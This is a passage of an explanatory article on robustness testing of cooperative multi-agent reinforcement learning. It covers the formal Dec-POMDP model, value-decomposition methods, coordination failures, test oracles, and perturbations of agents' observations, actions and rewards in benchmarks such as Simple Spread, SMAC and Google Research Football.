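# Robustness testing of cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning and the search for diverse failures

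## Teams of learned agents and what it means to test them

In cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, several agents learn by trial and error to maximise a shared reward. The agents may be self-driving vehicles, a city's traffic signals or the players on a simulated football team. In robustness testing, a tester runs the trained team from unusual starting positions, or disturbs what the agents observe and do, and looks for runs in which the team fails. One weakness can cause thousands of nearly identical failures, so much of the work is finding failures that differ from one another.

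In ordinary reinforcement learning, a single agent observes the state of its environment at each time step, takes an action and receives a number, the reward. It isn't told which action was right, so it has to discover by trial and error which actions add up to the most reward over a whole run, or episode. It learns a policy, which is a rule, usually a neural network, that turns observations into actions. *A Survey of Progress on Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Open Environment* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) lists what gets harder with several agents. Each agent sees only part of the situation, and its teammates change their behaviour while it is learning. A shared reward does not show which agents earned it. The number of possible combinations of actions grows exponentially with the size of the team.

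### Two agents, two landmarks

*Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments* (Lowe, Wu and colleagues, 2017) described a small task called cooperative navigation, now usually known as Simple Spread. Agents move about a flat square and have to cover a set of landmarks without bumping into each other. At every step, the team's reward falls by the distance from each landmark to the nearest agent, and an agent loses a further 1 for each collision. Farama Foundation's *Simple Spread*, a maintained public version, weights the distance and collision penalties equally by default and stops after 25 steps.

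If the landmarks are at (−0.5, 0) and (0.5, 0) and the agents start at (0, 0.5) and (0, −0.5), each agent is about 0.71 from either landmark, so the positions don't determine which agent should go to which. If the agents split up, each landmark has an agent on it and the distance penalty falls to zero. If both go left, the right landmark is 1 unit from the nearest agent, and the team's penalty is 1 per step. In the Farama Foundation's code the agents are discs of radius 0.15, so two on the same landmark also collide. With the distance and collision penalties weighted equally, each agent then gets 0.5 × (−1) + 0.5 × (−1) = −1 per step, against 0 for splitting up.

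Whether the reward is really shared depends on the version. *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (2026) points out that the original code applies the collision penalty to the whole team. The Farama version applies it only to the agents that collide. With two agents this makes no difference, since every collision involves both, but with three or more the agents' rewards can differ.

### The formal model

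The standard model of such a problem is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. Amato (2024), in *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution*, defines it as a tuple of nine parts, ⟨I, S, {Aᵢ}, T, R, {Ωᵢ}, O, H, γ⟩:

- I is the set of agents. The example has two.
- S is the set of states, together with a distribution b₀ over starting states. In Simple Spread b₀ scatters agents and landmarks uniformly over the square, with the agents at rest.
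- Aᵢ is the set of actions open to agent i: do nothing, or move left, right, down or up. One action from each agent makes a joint action **a**, so two agents have 5 × 5 = 25 of them.
- T(s, **a**, s′) is the probability that joint action **a** in state s leads to state s′.
- R(s, **a**) is the reward, a single number for the team.
- Ωᵢ is the set of observations that agent i can receive. In the example an observation is twelve numbers: the agent's own velocity and position, the relative positions of both landmarks and of the teammate, and two slots for messages, which stay at zero.
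- O gives the probability of each combination of observations after a joint action and the state it led to.
- H is the horizon, the number of steps in an episode.
- γ, between 0 and 1, is the discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less.

A solution is a joint policy **π**: one policy πᵢ per agent, each mapping that agent's own history of observations and actions, hᵢ, to its next action. The aim is to maximise the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where rₜ is the team's reward at step t. "Decentralised" means that no agent can look up what another has seen or is about to do. This restriction makes optimal solutions hard to compute. Amato notes that solving a finite-horizon Dec-POMDP optimally is NEXP-complete, which in the worst case requires essentially doubly exponential computation. For any problem of interesting size, the trained team's joint policy therefore only approximates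 an optimal one, and nobody knows in advance where the approximation is bad.

### Training together, acting apart

Many of these methods rest on Q-values. A Q-value Q(s, a) is an agent's estimate of the total future reward if it takes action a now and acts as well as it can afterwards. Q-learning improves the estimate after every step:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

The bracket compares the old estimate with the sum of the reward just received and the best value available in the next state. The learning rate α sets how far the estimate moves. Deep Q-learning stores the estimates in a neural network instead of a table.

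A team needs a joint action-value, Q(**h**, **a**), which estimates the team's future reward for a joint action given every agent's history. Learning it directly becomes impractical as the team grows, since ten agents with five actions each have almost ten million joint actions. In *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*, Sunehag, Lever and colleagues (2017) found problems with both independent and centralized learning. When each agent learns on its own from the team reward, it receives credit or blame for things a teammate did out of its sight. A single central learner tends to produce a "lazy agent", which happens when one agent becomes useful first and the second learns to do nothing because its exploration lowers the team's reward.

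The usual compromise is centralised training with decentralised execution. During training, which takes place in a simulator, the algorithm may use the full state and every agent's observations. Afterwards each agent acts on its own history alone. Four algorithms of this kind recur in the testing literature:

- VDN, the value-decomposition networks of Sunehag and colleagues, approximates the joint action-value by a sum of individual ones: Q(**h**, **a**) ≈ Q₁(h₁, a₁) + … + Qₙ(hₙ, aₙ).
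- QMIX replaces the sum with a small "mixing" network. Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues (2020), in *Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, keep that network's weights non-negative, which guarantees ∂Q_tot/∂Qᵢ ≥ 0, where Q_tot is the mixed team value. Raising one agent's value can never lower the team's.
- MADDPG, from Lowe and colleagues, gives every agent an actor, which picks actions from local observations, and a critic, which rates them during training with knowledge of all agents' observations and actions.
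- MAPPO is a team version of PPO, an algorithm that adjusts action probabilities directly. Yu, Velu and colleagues (2021), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games*, add a value function that may see global information, and use it only in training.

Centralized training helps agents avoid collisions. In cooperative navigation with two agents, Lowe and colleagues report about half as many collisions per episode for MADDPG as for agents trained separately with DDPG, the single-agent algorithm that MADDPG extends.

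VDN's sum and QMIX's monotonicity both ensure that the team's estimated value never falls when one agent's value rises. Each agent can therefore choose the action with its own highest Q-value, and the resulting joint action is also the best one according to the joint estimate, without a search through all the combinations.

The symmetric start illustrates this limitation. In a simplified episode, each agent chooses left or right once, and the team receives −1 if the choices match and 0 if they differ. A sum would need Q₁(left) + Q₂(left) = −1 and Q₁(right) + Q₂(right) = −1, so the four terms would total −2. It would also need Q₁(left) + Q₂(right) = 0 and Q₁(right) + Q₂(left) = 0, so the same four terms would have to total 0, which is impossible. QMIX cannot represent these values either. Agent 1 should prefer right when agent 2 goes left and left when agent 2 goes right, but a monotonic mixture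 allows only one ranking of agent 1's actions. More generally, according to Amato, the factorisation should fail when an agent's best action depends on what others do at the same time step.

Training may still settle on a convention, such as agent 1 going left and agent 2 going right, because only one of the best joint actions has to get the highest value. But when the agents' values are summed, the reverse assignment, which is just as good, gets the lowest value of the four joint actions. The Q-values a tester reads can therefore be wrong in this way even when the team behaves well.

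Many teams also share parameters, meaning that all agents run copies of one network. Yu and colleagues do this wherever the agents have identical observation and action spaces, because it makes learning more efficient. The copies can still behave differently because they receive different inputs, and Sunehag and colleagues add a label for the agent's role where specialisation is useful. However, any flaw in the shared network is present in every agent. In *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Mao and colleagues (2025) ran more than 82,000 experiments and found that parameter sharing, a standard choice for raising cooperative scores, can hurt performance under disturbances.

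### Two larger simulators

Simple Spread is small enough to reason about by hand. To study harder cooperation, researchers use more complex games. *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (Samvelyan, Rashid and colleagues, 2019) introduced SMAC, a set of battles in the strategy game StarCraft II. Each agent controls one unit, which sees to a radius of 9 and shoots to a radius of 6. The agent cannot tell a teammate who is out of sight from a dead one. The game's built-in script controls the enemy, and a battle that runs out of time counts as a defeat. To win, units have to concentrate their fire on one enemy after another without firing more shots than they need to kill each one.

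Scores on SMAC are very high, with one variant of MAPPO reaching a median win rate of at least 84% on all 23 maps that Yu and colleagues tried. But in *SMACv2*, Ellis, Cook and colleagues (2022) trained teams whose agents received only their own identity and the current time step. On several maps these blind teams did as well as sighted ones, and they failed completely on only four. SMAC always starts a given map with the same units in the same places, so a team can win by replaying a memorised sequence. A win rate from one fixed start is therefore almost no evidence of how a team would do from a slightly different one. SMACv2 draws starting positions and unit types at random for each episode. *LLM-Guided Communication for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still uses it, testing on its five-against-five battles.

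The other common environment is *Google Research Football* (Kurach, Raichuk and colleagues, 2019), a physics-based simulator with eleven players a side, matches of 3,000 frames and a rule-based opponent of adjustable strength. A team receives +1 for scoring a goal and −1 for conceding one. An optional reward adds up to +1 for carrying the ball towards the opponent's end. The paper's benchmarks covered only single-agent play, and *Boosting Studies of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning on Google Research Football Environment* (2023) later standardised the team settings.

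Much of the multi-agent work uses the Football Academy, a set of short drills such as a pass and a shot against a keeper. Agents there typically see the whole pitch, as in *Intrinsic Action Tendency Consistency for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024), which makes coordination easier than in a true Dec-POMDP. Even so, the teams that Yu and colleagues trained with MAPPO succeeded in only 66% to 95% of attempts, depending on the drill. The simulator adds randomness by default, so the same starting position can lead to different outcomes. Testers can switch this off with a deterministic mode to replay a failure exactly.

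### Testing a finished team

*Testing for Coordination Failures in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Gross, Betten and Spieker, 2026) gives definitions that apply to most of the field. The system under test is the trained agents together with their environment. A test case is a valid starting state, and executing it means running the team from that state for one episode and recording the reward and events. If the tester also applies perturbations, which are deliberate changes to what agents observe, do or tell each other, these are part of the test case too. An oracle is the rule that decides whether a run counts as a failure.

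In the two-agent example, a test case without perturbations consists of eight numbers, the coordinates of two agents and two landmarks. If each number can take just 20 values, there are 25.6 billion starting states. Gross and colleagues limited each testing method to 1,000 episodes, and limits like this are why so much of the research concerns how to choose episodes. They counted an episode as a failure if its reward fell more than two standard deviations below the policy's own average. Random starts waste most of the episodes, because the trained teams in their four environments failed in at most 5.6% of random episodes, and in some cases hardly ever.

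How well a tester can choose tests depends on their access to the agents. In white-box testing, the tester can read the agents' networks, including any Q-values. This is realistic for developers who check their own team before release. In black-box testing, the tester has only observations, actions and outcomes, as with agents from another supplier. The information available to a white-box tester also depends on the training algorithm. VDN and QMIX give each agent Q-values over its own actions, while a MAPPO agent's policy gives only action probabilities.

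Testing and training both run many episodes in a simulator, but training keeps changing the networks to raise the average reward, while a tester freezes them and looks for the worst cases. The average can stay high even if the team fails every time from a small region of starting states. If 1,000 independent episodes with randomly drawn starts all pass, the failure rate over the distribution they were drawn from is below about 0.3% with 95% confidence. But if the tester picks starts because they look risky, the share that fail no longer estimates how often the team would fail in use.

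Formal verification tries to prove that a property, such as "the agents never collide", holds from every starting state within stated bounds. It needs a mathematical model of the environment and has to account for all the agents' networks together, over every step of the episode. This is hard for anything like a football match, because the joint state and action spaces grow exponentially with the number of agents. Testing needs only a working simulator and can find failures, but it cannot prove that none remain.

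## How a team's failure differs from a single agent's, and how a tester recognises it

When a single trained agent fails, either its policy chose badly or no policy could have done better. A team can also fail because its agents' choices are incompatible, even though each agent takes the action that its own value estimates rank highest. Gross and colleagues call this a coordination failure, and their definition excludes failures caused by one agent's inability to act well alone. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) uses "miscoordination" for much the same thing and treats it as the simplest kind of cooperation failure, since the agents all have the same objective.

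### Sensible choices that clash

In the earlier example, two agents start at equal distances from two landmarks. Suppose each agent can go left, go right or stay where it is. With the distance and collision penalties weighted equally, each agent receives the following reward per step once any movement is over:

| | Agent 2 goes left | Agent 2 goes right | Agent 2 stays |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 goes left** | −1 | 0 | −0.35 |
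| **Agent 1 goes right** | 0 | −1 | −0.35 |
| **Agent 1 stays** | −0.35 | −0.35 | −0.71 |

If only one agent moves, the uncovered landmark is 0.71 from the agent that stayed, and half that distance counts as a penalty. If neither moves, both landmarks are 0.71 away.

Now suppose that in training each agent's partner went left half the time and right half the time. Going left was then worth 0.5 × (−1) + 0.5 × 0 = −0.5 on average, and so was going right. Staying was worth −0.35 whichever way the partner went. Each agent's greedy choice is therefore to stay, but when both stay the team gets −0.71, about twice the loss that either agent's estimate predicts. Each estimate was accurate for the partner's behaviour in training. Further training at this position would correct the estimates, but training may rarely have visited it, and the tester works with frozen networks.

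This error is called relative overgeneralisation. An agent values an action by its average reward across everything its partner might do, so a safe, mediocre action looks better than one that is excellent when the partner responds correctly. *Action-Graph Policies* (2026) provoked the error in small matrix games by adding a penalty for clashing choices, and the success rates of all the standard methods it compared fell substantially.

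A tester also cannot always say which agent was at fault. If both go left, sending either one right fixes the run completely, so neither choice was wrong in itself. If both stay, changing only one agent's action cannot bring the penalty to zero. A tester who examines the agents one at a time could find no fault in either.

The risk of such clashes depends partly on how the team learned. In *Revisiting Some Common Practices in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Fu, Yu and colleagues (2022) analysed a version with two choices, which they call the XOR game and which pays 1 if the agents choose differently and 0 otherwise. They proved that no value-decomposition method can represent these payoffs if it builds the best joint action from the agents' separate greedy actions, so the limitation described earlier extends beyond VDN and QMIX.

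They also proved that sharing one policy can limit how often agents split up. If both agents see the same thing and each chooses left with probability α, they split up with probability 2α(1 − α), which is never more than 0.5. Agents with separate policies can learn one of the two perfect solutions if they adjust their action probabilities directly. The limit does not apply in Simple Spread because the agents see different positions.

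### Errors that teammates absorb

Zhou and Liu (2023) point out in *Robustness Testing for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that a bad action by one agent need not make the team fail. A single agent has to recover from its mistakes alone, but in StarCraft II a teammate can heal or guard a unit that has made one.

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Wolfpack Adversarial Attack for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, measured what happens when such help fails. They overrode the actions of teams trained with QMIX on six SMAC maps:

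| What the researchers overrode | Average win rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 98.7% |
| Random agents' actions at random times | 78.6% |
| One agent at a time, using trained attackers | 69.6% |
| One agent, then the teammates likely to help it | 39.4% |

Some of the last drop may come from overriding more agents, since the follow-up can hit several at once. But on the two maps where Lee and colleagues varied the attack, overriding the likely helpers did more damage than overriding the agents nearest to the first victim, so the loss of help itself seems to matter. The effect varies by map. On one map with three units a side, the team won more battles when the attack also hit helpers (84.4%) than against the attackers that picked one agent at a time (72.4%).

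Teammates cannot always compensate for one agent's errors. In *On the Robustness of Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Lin, Dzeparoska and colleagues (2020) disturbed the observations of one agent in a StarCraft II team and cut the team's reward from 20 to 9.4. An agent's error can also spread, so the agent that visibly fails may not be the one that made the first error. A tester has to let the run continue and judge the team's result, because a wrong action alone does not show whether the team will fail.

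### Many combinations and no obvious culprit

Suppose a tester wants to force one wrong action at one step of a 25-step episode, and each agent has five actions, one of them right. With a single agent, there are 25 × 4 = 100 possible tests. With ten agents there are 1,000, because any of them could make the error. If two of the ten err at the same step, there are 45 pairs of agents, 16 combinations of wrong actions and 25 steps, which makes 18,000 tests. For three agents the number is 192,000, far more than the budget of 1,000 episodes that Gross and colleagues set.

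The tester doesn't know in advance which agents will go wrong, and ten agents can form 1,023 groups of one or more. This undermines a common technique from single-agent testing, in which the tester trains an adversary to mislead the agent. Zhou and Liu note that such an adversary learns to attack a fixed set of victims, so the tester must retrain it whenever the set changes. They instead search for the agents whose actions matter most at each time step.

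Training also misses some combinations because there are so many. Atif, Atif and colleagues (2026), in *Does Centralized Learning Help Embodied Agents Coordinate*, trained two predators to chase two prey on a grid. Each pair had 25 joint actions. On a 5 × 5 grid the four animals had about 280,000 possible arrangements, and in 200,000 episodes the agents visited nearly all of them many times. An 8 × 8 grid allowed 11.3 million arrangements. With the same amount of training, the agents reached only about half of them, most just once or twice, and had mostly never tried the best joint action.

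On the larger grid, the rule for breaking ties between equally valued actions determined which learning method performed best. The agents had already passed a check that they could beat random opponents. A team can therefore seem competent while its behaviour in rare states depends on an arbitrary default in the code.

### Overfitting to training partners

In one training run, agent 1 may learn to go left and agent 2 to go right, while in a second run they learn the reverse. If a tester then pairs agent 1 from the first run with agent 2 from the second, both go left, even though each coordinated perfectly with its original teammate.

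Researchers measure this dependence with cross-play, which combines agents from separate training runs. They subtract the average cross-play score from the average score of agents playing with their own training partners. *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (2026) explains that a large gap reveals reliance on arbitrary conventions from training. In *OvercookedV2*, Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) found another cause of the gap. They trained ten agents for each of five kitchen layouts in Overcooked, a cooking game where two chefs prepare and deliver dishes.

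| Layout | Own partner | Partner from another run | Gap | Gap after training from more varied states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 2 | 4 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 0 | 1 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 118 | 71 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 61 | 8 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 104 | 44 |

The last column comes from an experiment that separates the effect of clashing conventions from that of unfamiliar states. Gessler and colleagues collected states that arose when agents from different training runs played together, then started training episodes from those states. Each agent still trained only with its own partner, so agents from separate runs could not agree on a convention. The gap nearly vanished in Forced Coordination and shrank by more than half in Counter Circuit.

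They concluded that poor coverage of states caused most of the problem in Overcooked. A partner who moves or times things slightly differently leads the agent into states it has never seen. The evidence is weaker for Coordination Ring, where the cross-play score doubled to 198 but a gap of 71 remained.

Agents don't always overfit to their training partners. In *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026), simulated drivers from five separate training runs did about as well with each other as with partners from their own run. *IPPO Learns the Game, Not the Team* (2025) found that agents trained with a simple independent method handled new teammates about as well as agents trained with a rotating set of teammates. Testers have to measure for each task how much performance drops with new partners, if at all.

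Even if the same agents always work together, a faulty sensor can make one of them behave in unfamiliar ways, and the rest of the team may then be in states that never came up in training.

### Lazy agents

Sunehag and colleagues described another failure that only a team can have, the lazy agent. In their football example, the weaker of two players learns not to shoot, because its shots give a worse result on average. This is a problem of credit assignment, or working out how much each agent contributed to the team's reward. *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (2025) describes lazy agents as a persistent problem in teams of language models too.

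A team's score may look acceptable when only one agent is active, as long as that agent can do the work. A tester can check for this by replacing one agent with one that acts at random. Atif and colleagues use this kind of replacement in a measure they call "the pair beats its parts". They take the number of prey a trained pair catches per step beyond what two random predators catch, then subtract the same gain for each trained predator when it hunts with a random partner.

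Suppose two random predators catch 0.02 prey per step, a trained pair catches 0.10, and each trained predator catches 0.06 with a random partner. The pair gains 0.08 over the random predators and each individual gains 0.04, so the measure is 0.08 − 0.04 − 0.04 = 0. Both predators are competent, but they gain nothing from hunting together. Now suppose the trained pair catches 0.06, the first predator also catches 0.06 with a random partner, and the second catches only 0.02. The measure is again zero, but this time the second predator contributes nothing, so a tester needs the individual results to identify the lazy agent.

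### Deciding that a run has failed

The tester's oracle turns these possibilities into a verdict on each run. Gross and colleagues base theirs on the return, the total reward over an episode. They first run the team from randomly drawn starting states and use the distribution of returns to set a threshold θ. A test case τ fails if its return R(τ) falls below θ. One way to set the threshold is

θ = μ − kσ,

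where μ is the mean return, σ is the standard deviation and k determines how bad a run has to be. Another is to put θ at a low quantile, such as the 5th percentile.

Gross and colleagues use k = 2 to describe how robust each team is. If returns followed a normal distribution, this threshold would label about 2.3% of random episodes as failures, so a higher rate shows a long tail of bad runs. They use the 5th percentile to compare testing methods, because random testing then has a failure rate of about 5% for every team. Ties can raise that rate. In Coin Collector, a grid game in which agents gather coins, so many episodes had exactly the threshold return that one team's baseline rate was 8.6%.

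The threshold for failure depends on the team's own record, so a team that always performs badly is not counted as failing often. Gross and colleagues tested Simple Spread teams at different stages of training. One partly trained team had an average return of −192 and the fully trained team −57, yet by the percentile rule both failed in 5% of random episodes.

An event oracle avoids this problem by checking for a specific event, such as a crash. *Reusable Test Suites for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defines this oracle as a function that takes the record of a whole run and returns 0 for a pass or 1 for a failure. The paper also fixes the simulator's random numbers so the same test always gives the same verdict. In an example from *Gimitest* (2026), a testing tool, a spaceship starts high up with little fuel, and the oracle checks whether it lands without crashing or running out of fuel.

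Such a verdict is easy to explain, but it requires a suitable event. Simple Spread has no built-in failure event. Two of the other games that Gross and colleagues used have conditions that end an episode, but these occurred in every episode they recorded, so they could not distinguish good runs from bad. An event oracle also misses behaviour that is merely poor. *Learning from the Test* (2026) observes that most recent testing methods look for catastrophes and that there is no clear oracle for judging whether a policy is as good as it should be. One candidate is regret, the gap between the team's return and what a better policy would have achieved from the same state.

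A tester can also check a team for failures that make no sense for one agent, such as unfairness. *FairTest* (2026) uses Jain's fairness index, which is 1 when every agent gets an equal share and 1/n when one of n agents gets everything. In a task with three agents and three landmarks, a run fails if the index is 0.80 or lower. If two agents get equal shares and the third gets nothing, the index is (1 + 1 + 0)² / (3 × (1² + 1² + 0²)) = 0.67, so the run fails even if the team's total reward is high.

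### Failures that nobody could have avoided

A crash or a low return doesn't prove that the policy was at fault, because any policy might have done badly from that starting state. To check this directly, a tester would have to know the best possible policy. Eniser, Gros and colleagues (2022), in *Metamorphic Relations via Relaxations*, instead compare two related states. If a policy succeeds from a hard state but fails from an easier version of it, the failure was avoidable. In their driving game, the tester makes a state easier by removing a car ahead of the agent, since any driving decisions that avoid a crash in the heavier traffic would also avoid one in the lighter traffic.

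The argument also works when outcomes are random. Let P(s) be the probability that the tested policy fails from state s, and P\*(s) the lowest probability that any policy could achieve. If t is an easier version of s, then P\*(t) ≤ P\*(s). If the tested policy nevertheless fails more often from t, then

P(t) > P(s) ≥ P\*(s) ≥ P\*(t),

so some other policy would fail less often from t. Testers call this a metamorphic oracle, because it checks how the result changes when the input changes in a known way.

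In the driving game, Eniser and colleagues could also compute exactly which states made the policy fail more often than it had to. There were 589 such states, and their oracle found an average of 553 of them. This check matters most when failure is unavoidable in many situations. In a game about landing a spacecraft, at least half of the failures were unavoidable, and a simple crash detector would have reported them all as bugs.

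The method can take about 25,000 runs per state, because the oracle tries up to 500 harder versions of the state and runs the policy 50 times on each to estimate how often it fails. A variant that fixes the random numbers needs only about 500 runs, but it found fewer bugs because it considers only one way the environment might behave. A pass also proves little, since the policy may fail on both versions of an avoidable situation.

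Eniser and colleagues tested only single-agent games, but their reasoning should also apply to teams. Suppose a StarCraft team beats six enemies, then loses from the same position after the tester removes one of them. If the removal really made the battle easier, the team probably could have played better. The comparison still wouldn't show whether the agents clashed or one of them played badly.

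### Do low returns indicate poor coordination?

Gross and colleagues checked how often their low-return episodes contained visible signs of poor coordination. In Simple Spread, they looked for collisions. In Speaker Listener, one agent knows which landmark is the goal and sends messages to the other, which has to go there, so they looked for episodes where the listener ended up nearest to a wrong landmark. They sampled 25,000 random episodes for each combination of game and training method. Training was either centralised, with all agents learning through one shared Q-network, or decentralised, with each agent having its own.

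| Event | Training | Share of failures with the event | Share of other episodes with the event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision | Centralised | 22.1% | 15.9% |
| Collision | Decentralised | 47.6% | 21.7% |
| Wrong landmark | Centralised | 98.6% | 64.5% |
| Wrong landmark | Decentralised | 99.2% | 64.4% |

The events were 1.4 to 2.2 times as common in failures as in other episodes, so the low-return label carries some information about coordination. Part of this association comes from the reward function, which penalises collisions and distance from the goal.

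The failure label also misses most collisions. About 5% of episodes count as failures, so only around one in ten of the decentralised team's episodes with a collision, and about one in fifteen of the centralised team's, fall below the threshold. A tester who cares about collisions therefore needs an event oracle for them.

Across all episodes, failures or not, the listener ended nearest to a wrong landmark about 66% of the time under both kinds of training. Speaker Listener has three landmarks, so a listener that ignored every message would be wrong about two thirds of the time. These teams may hardly have been communicating at all, but that counts as normal when the failure threshold is based on their own average.

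A tester also can't tell from a low return what went wrong. In the two-agent example, suppose one agent covers a landmark while the other is stuck at its starting point for all 25 steps. Ignoring travel time, each agent's return is 25 × (−0.35), or about −9. If instead both agents sit on the same landmark for nine steps and then separate, each agent's return is also −9. One agent couldn't act in the first case and the agents failed to coordinate in the second, but any threshold on the return gives both cases the same label.

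Events such as collisions don't conclusively distinguish a team's failure from a single agent's. More than half of the decentralised team's failures in Simple Spread involved no collision, and one agent can cause a collision by itself. Measuring whether the agents' moves depend on each other doesn't settle the question either. When Atif and colleagues tried this, their measure rose whenever both predators reacted to the same situation, even if neither was responding to the other.

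A tester can narrow down the cause by changing one agent and rerunning the test, as in cross-play or the random-partner test. With access to the networks, the tester can also look for a Q-value gap, a disagreement between the agents' estimates of how well the episode will go. Gross and colleagues claim only that their method finds low returns. They say their measure cannot distinguish types of failure, so they don't know how varied the failures they found are.

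## Perturbing observations, actions, rewards and messages

A team may do well from every starting state a tester tries and still fail when a camera is dirty, a motor jams or a radio link garbles a message. Testers imitate such faults by changing what an agent observes, does or receives from its teammates. They can also alter the simulator's settings, corrupt the rewards during training or replace whole agents. Comparing a disturbed run with an undisturbed one shows which errors the team tolerates and which ones spread between agents.

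### Noisy and misleading observations

The simplest perturbation adds a small error δᵢ to agent i's observation oᵢ:

o′ᵢ = oᵢ + δᵢ, where no entry of δᵢ is larger than ε in size.

The limit ε is the tester's budget. Drawing δᵢ at random imitates a noisy sensor and requires no knowledge of the agent.

A white-box tester can do more harm with the same budget. From the agent's network, the tester computes a gradient, which shows how strongly and in which direction each entry of the observation affects a Q-value. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) then moves every entry by the full ε in the harmful direction, in a single step. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Comprehensive Testing on the Robustness of Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, use the form

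o′ᵢ = oᵢ − ε · sign(∇Q(oᵢ, a\*)),

where a\* is the action the agent would otherwise have taken. This lowers the Q-value of a\*, so another action may overtake it.

An agent in Simple Spread observes twelve numbers. Suppose a one-unit increase in any of them raises or lowers the Q-value of the agent's preferred action by 0.1 and doesn't affect the other actions. Suppose the second-best action's Q-value is 0.07 lower. With ε = 0.1, FGSM lowers the preferred action's value by 12 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.12, so the agent switches. If the tester instead moves each number by 0.1 in a random direction, most of the effects cancel, and the agent switches only about 2% of the time.

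This difference grows with the size of the observation, because FGSM's effect is proportional to the number of entries, while the typical effect of random noise grows only with the square root of that number. For a StarCraft agent that observes 105 numbers, FGSM would move the Q-value about ten times as far as typical random noise.

That calculation treats the network as linear, but real networks are nonlinear. Projected gradient descent (PGD) therefore takes several smaller steps, recomputing the gradient after each one and keeping the result within the budget. It can still miss the worst perturbation. *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks* (2026) notes that searching from a single random starting point can underestimate the worst case, so it also uses the lowest success rate from five starting points.

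Because a MAPPO agent's policy has no Q-values to attack, Li and colleagues search for the observation that changes the agent's action probabilities the most. They also train an adversary by reinforcement learning to choose perturbations that lower the team's reward over a whole episode. Training the adversary takes far more computation, but it avoids a weakness of the gradient methods, which may only push an agent from one good action to another.

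### Faulty actions

To disturb an agent's actions, a tester mixes a bad policy π̂ᵢ into the agent's own:

π′ᵢ = (1 − ε)πᵢ + επ̂ᵢ.

At each step, the bad policy chooses the agent's action with probability ε. It may act at random, like a faulty motor, or take the action with the lowest Q-value. The tester may also train it to make the team fail.

The effect of ε depends on how many agents the tester disturbs, so a smaller ε can disrupt the team more if it applies to more agents. If ε is 0.2 for one agent, the bad policy acts on 20% of the steps. If ε is 0.1 for each of ten agents, the bad policy controls at least one of them on 1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65% of the steps.

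Very strong perturbations can also hide differences in robustness between teams. *Addressing Exogenous Variability in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) replaced each agent's action with a random one with probability 0.1, 0.2 or 0.4. Teams trained with its new method, LEICA, did clearly better than MAPPO teams at the two lower settings. At 0.4, in conditions seen in training, teams trained with either method won about 30% of the time.

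### Replacing whole agents

A hardware failure or a bad software update can change everything an agent does. To imitate this, Phan, Gabor and colleagues (2020), in *Learning and Testing Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems*, replace some of the team's members with "antagonists", agents trained to minimise the team's reward. If D is the set of replaced agents, then

π′ᵢ = antagonist i's policy if i is in D, and πᵢ otherwise.

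The share of replaced agents sets the difficulty of the test. The tester draws D at random for each episode and needs no access to the tested agents' networks.

Phan and colleagues tried this in a simulated factory, where four or eight agents carry out tasks at a grid of machines and then leave through an exit. Agents can pass each other only at certain points, so an antagonist can do damage just by blocking the way. The flaw probability is the average share of the remaining agents that fail to finish their tasks and reach the exit within 50 steps.

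Agents trained without antagonists depended heavily on their usual partners. When antagonists made up three quarters or more of the team, at most half of the remaining agents finished on average. Trained antagonists also exposed more failures than agents that acted at random. The best antagonists reached flaw probabilities of 0.67 with four agents and 0.71 with eight, while the random agents exceeded 0.5 only with eight.

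However, some of the difference may come from the number of agents replaced, since the random agents replaced half the team and the trained antagonists in this comparison replaced at least three quarters. The flaw probability also counts agents that would have failed anyway. One type of eight-agent team never got an agent through the factory, even in ordinary training.

The tests above fix the number of antagonists in advance, but a tester rarely knows how many agents will fail in use. Phan, Belzner and colleagues later criticised the assumption of a fixed number in *Resilient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Value Decomposition*, and proposed a training method for teams in which the number of changed agents varies.

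### Rewards, settings and messages

Altering the rewards tests the training process, because a finished team no longer learns from them. Guo and colleagues reverse the largest rewards in each training episode:

r′ = −r if r is above a threshold, and r otherwise.

The threshold determines what share of the rewards changes sign. These sign changes imitate a faulty reward signal or someone tampering with the training data. They show how easily training can go wrong, but not how an already trained team will cope with a fault.

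To disturb the environment, a tester changes the simulator's parameters, such as the top speed of a vehicle. The probability of moving from one state to the next then becomes T_u(s, **a**, s′), where u is the set of changed parameters. Li and colleagues draw 50 such sets at random from fixed ranges and report the worst result:

worst result = min {R(π, u₁), …, R(π, u₅₀)},

where R(π, u) is the team's return under parameters u. They vary solar power and electricity demand by up to 30% either way in one simulated grid, and the top speed of cars between 25 and 35 metres per second. Their list also includes reward settings, such as the penalty for a collision between drones. A lower score can therefore mean that the scoring rule changed while the drones flew as before.

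*Distributionally Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Robust Value Factorization* (2026) trains teams with partial views and one shared reward to cope with an environment that differs from the training simulator. It notes that earlier work often assumes agents can see everything or receive individual rewards, either of which makes the problem easier.

Some teams also exchange messages while they act. If m is the message that one agent receives from another, the tester replaces it with a nearby message m′:

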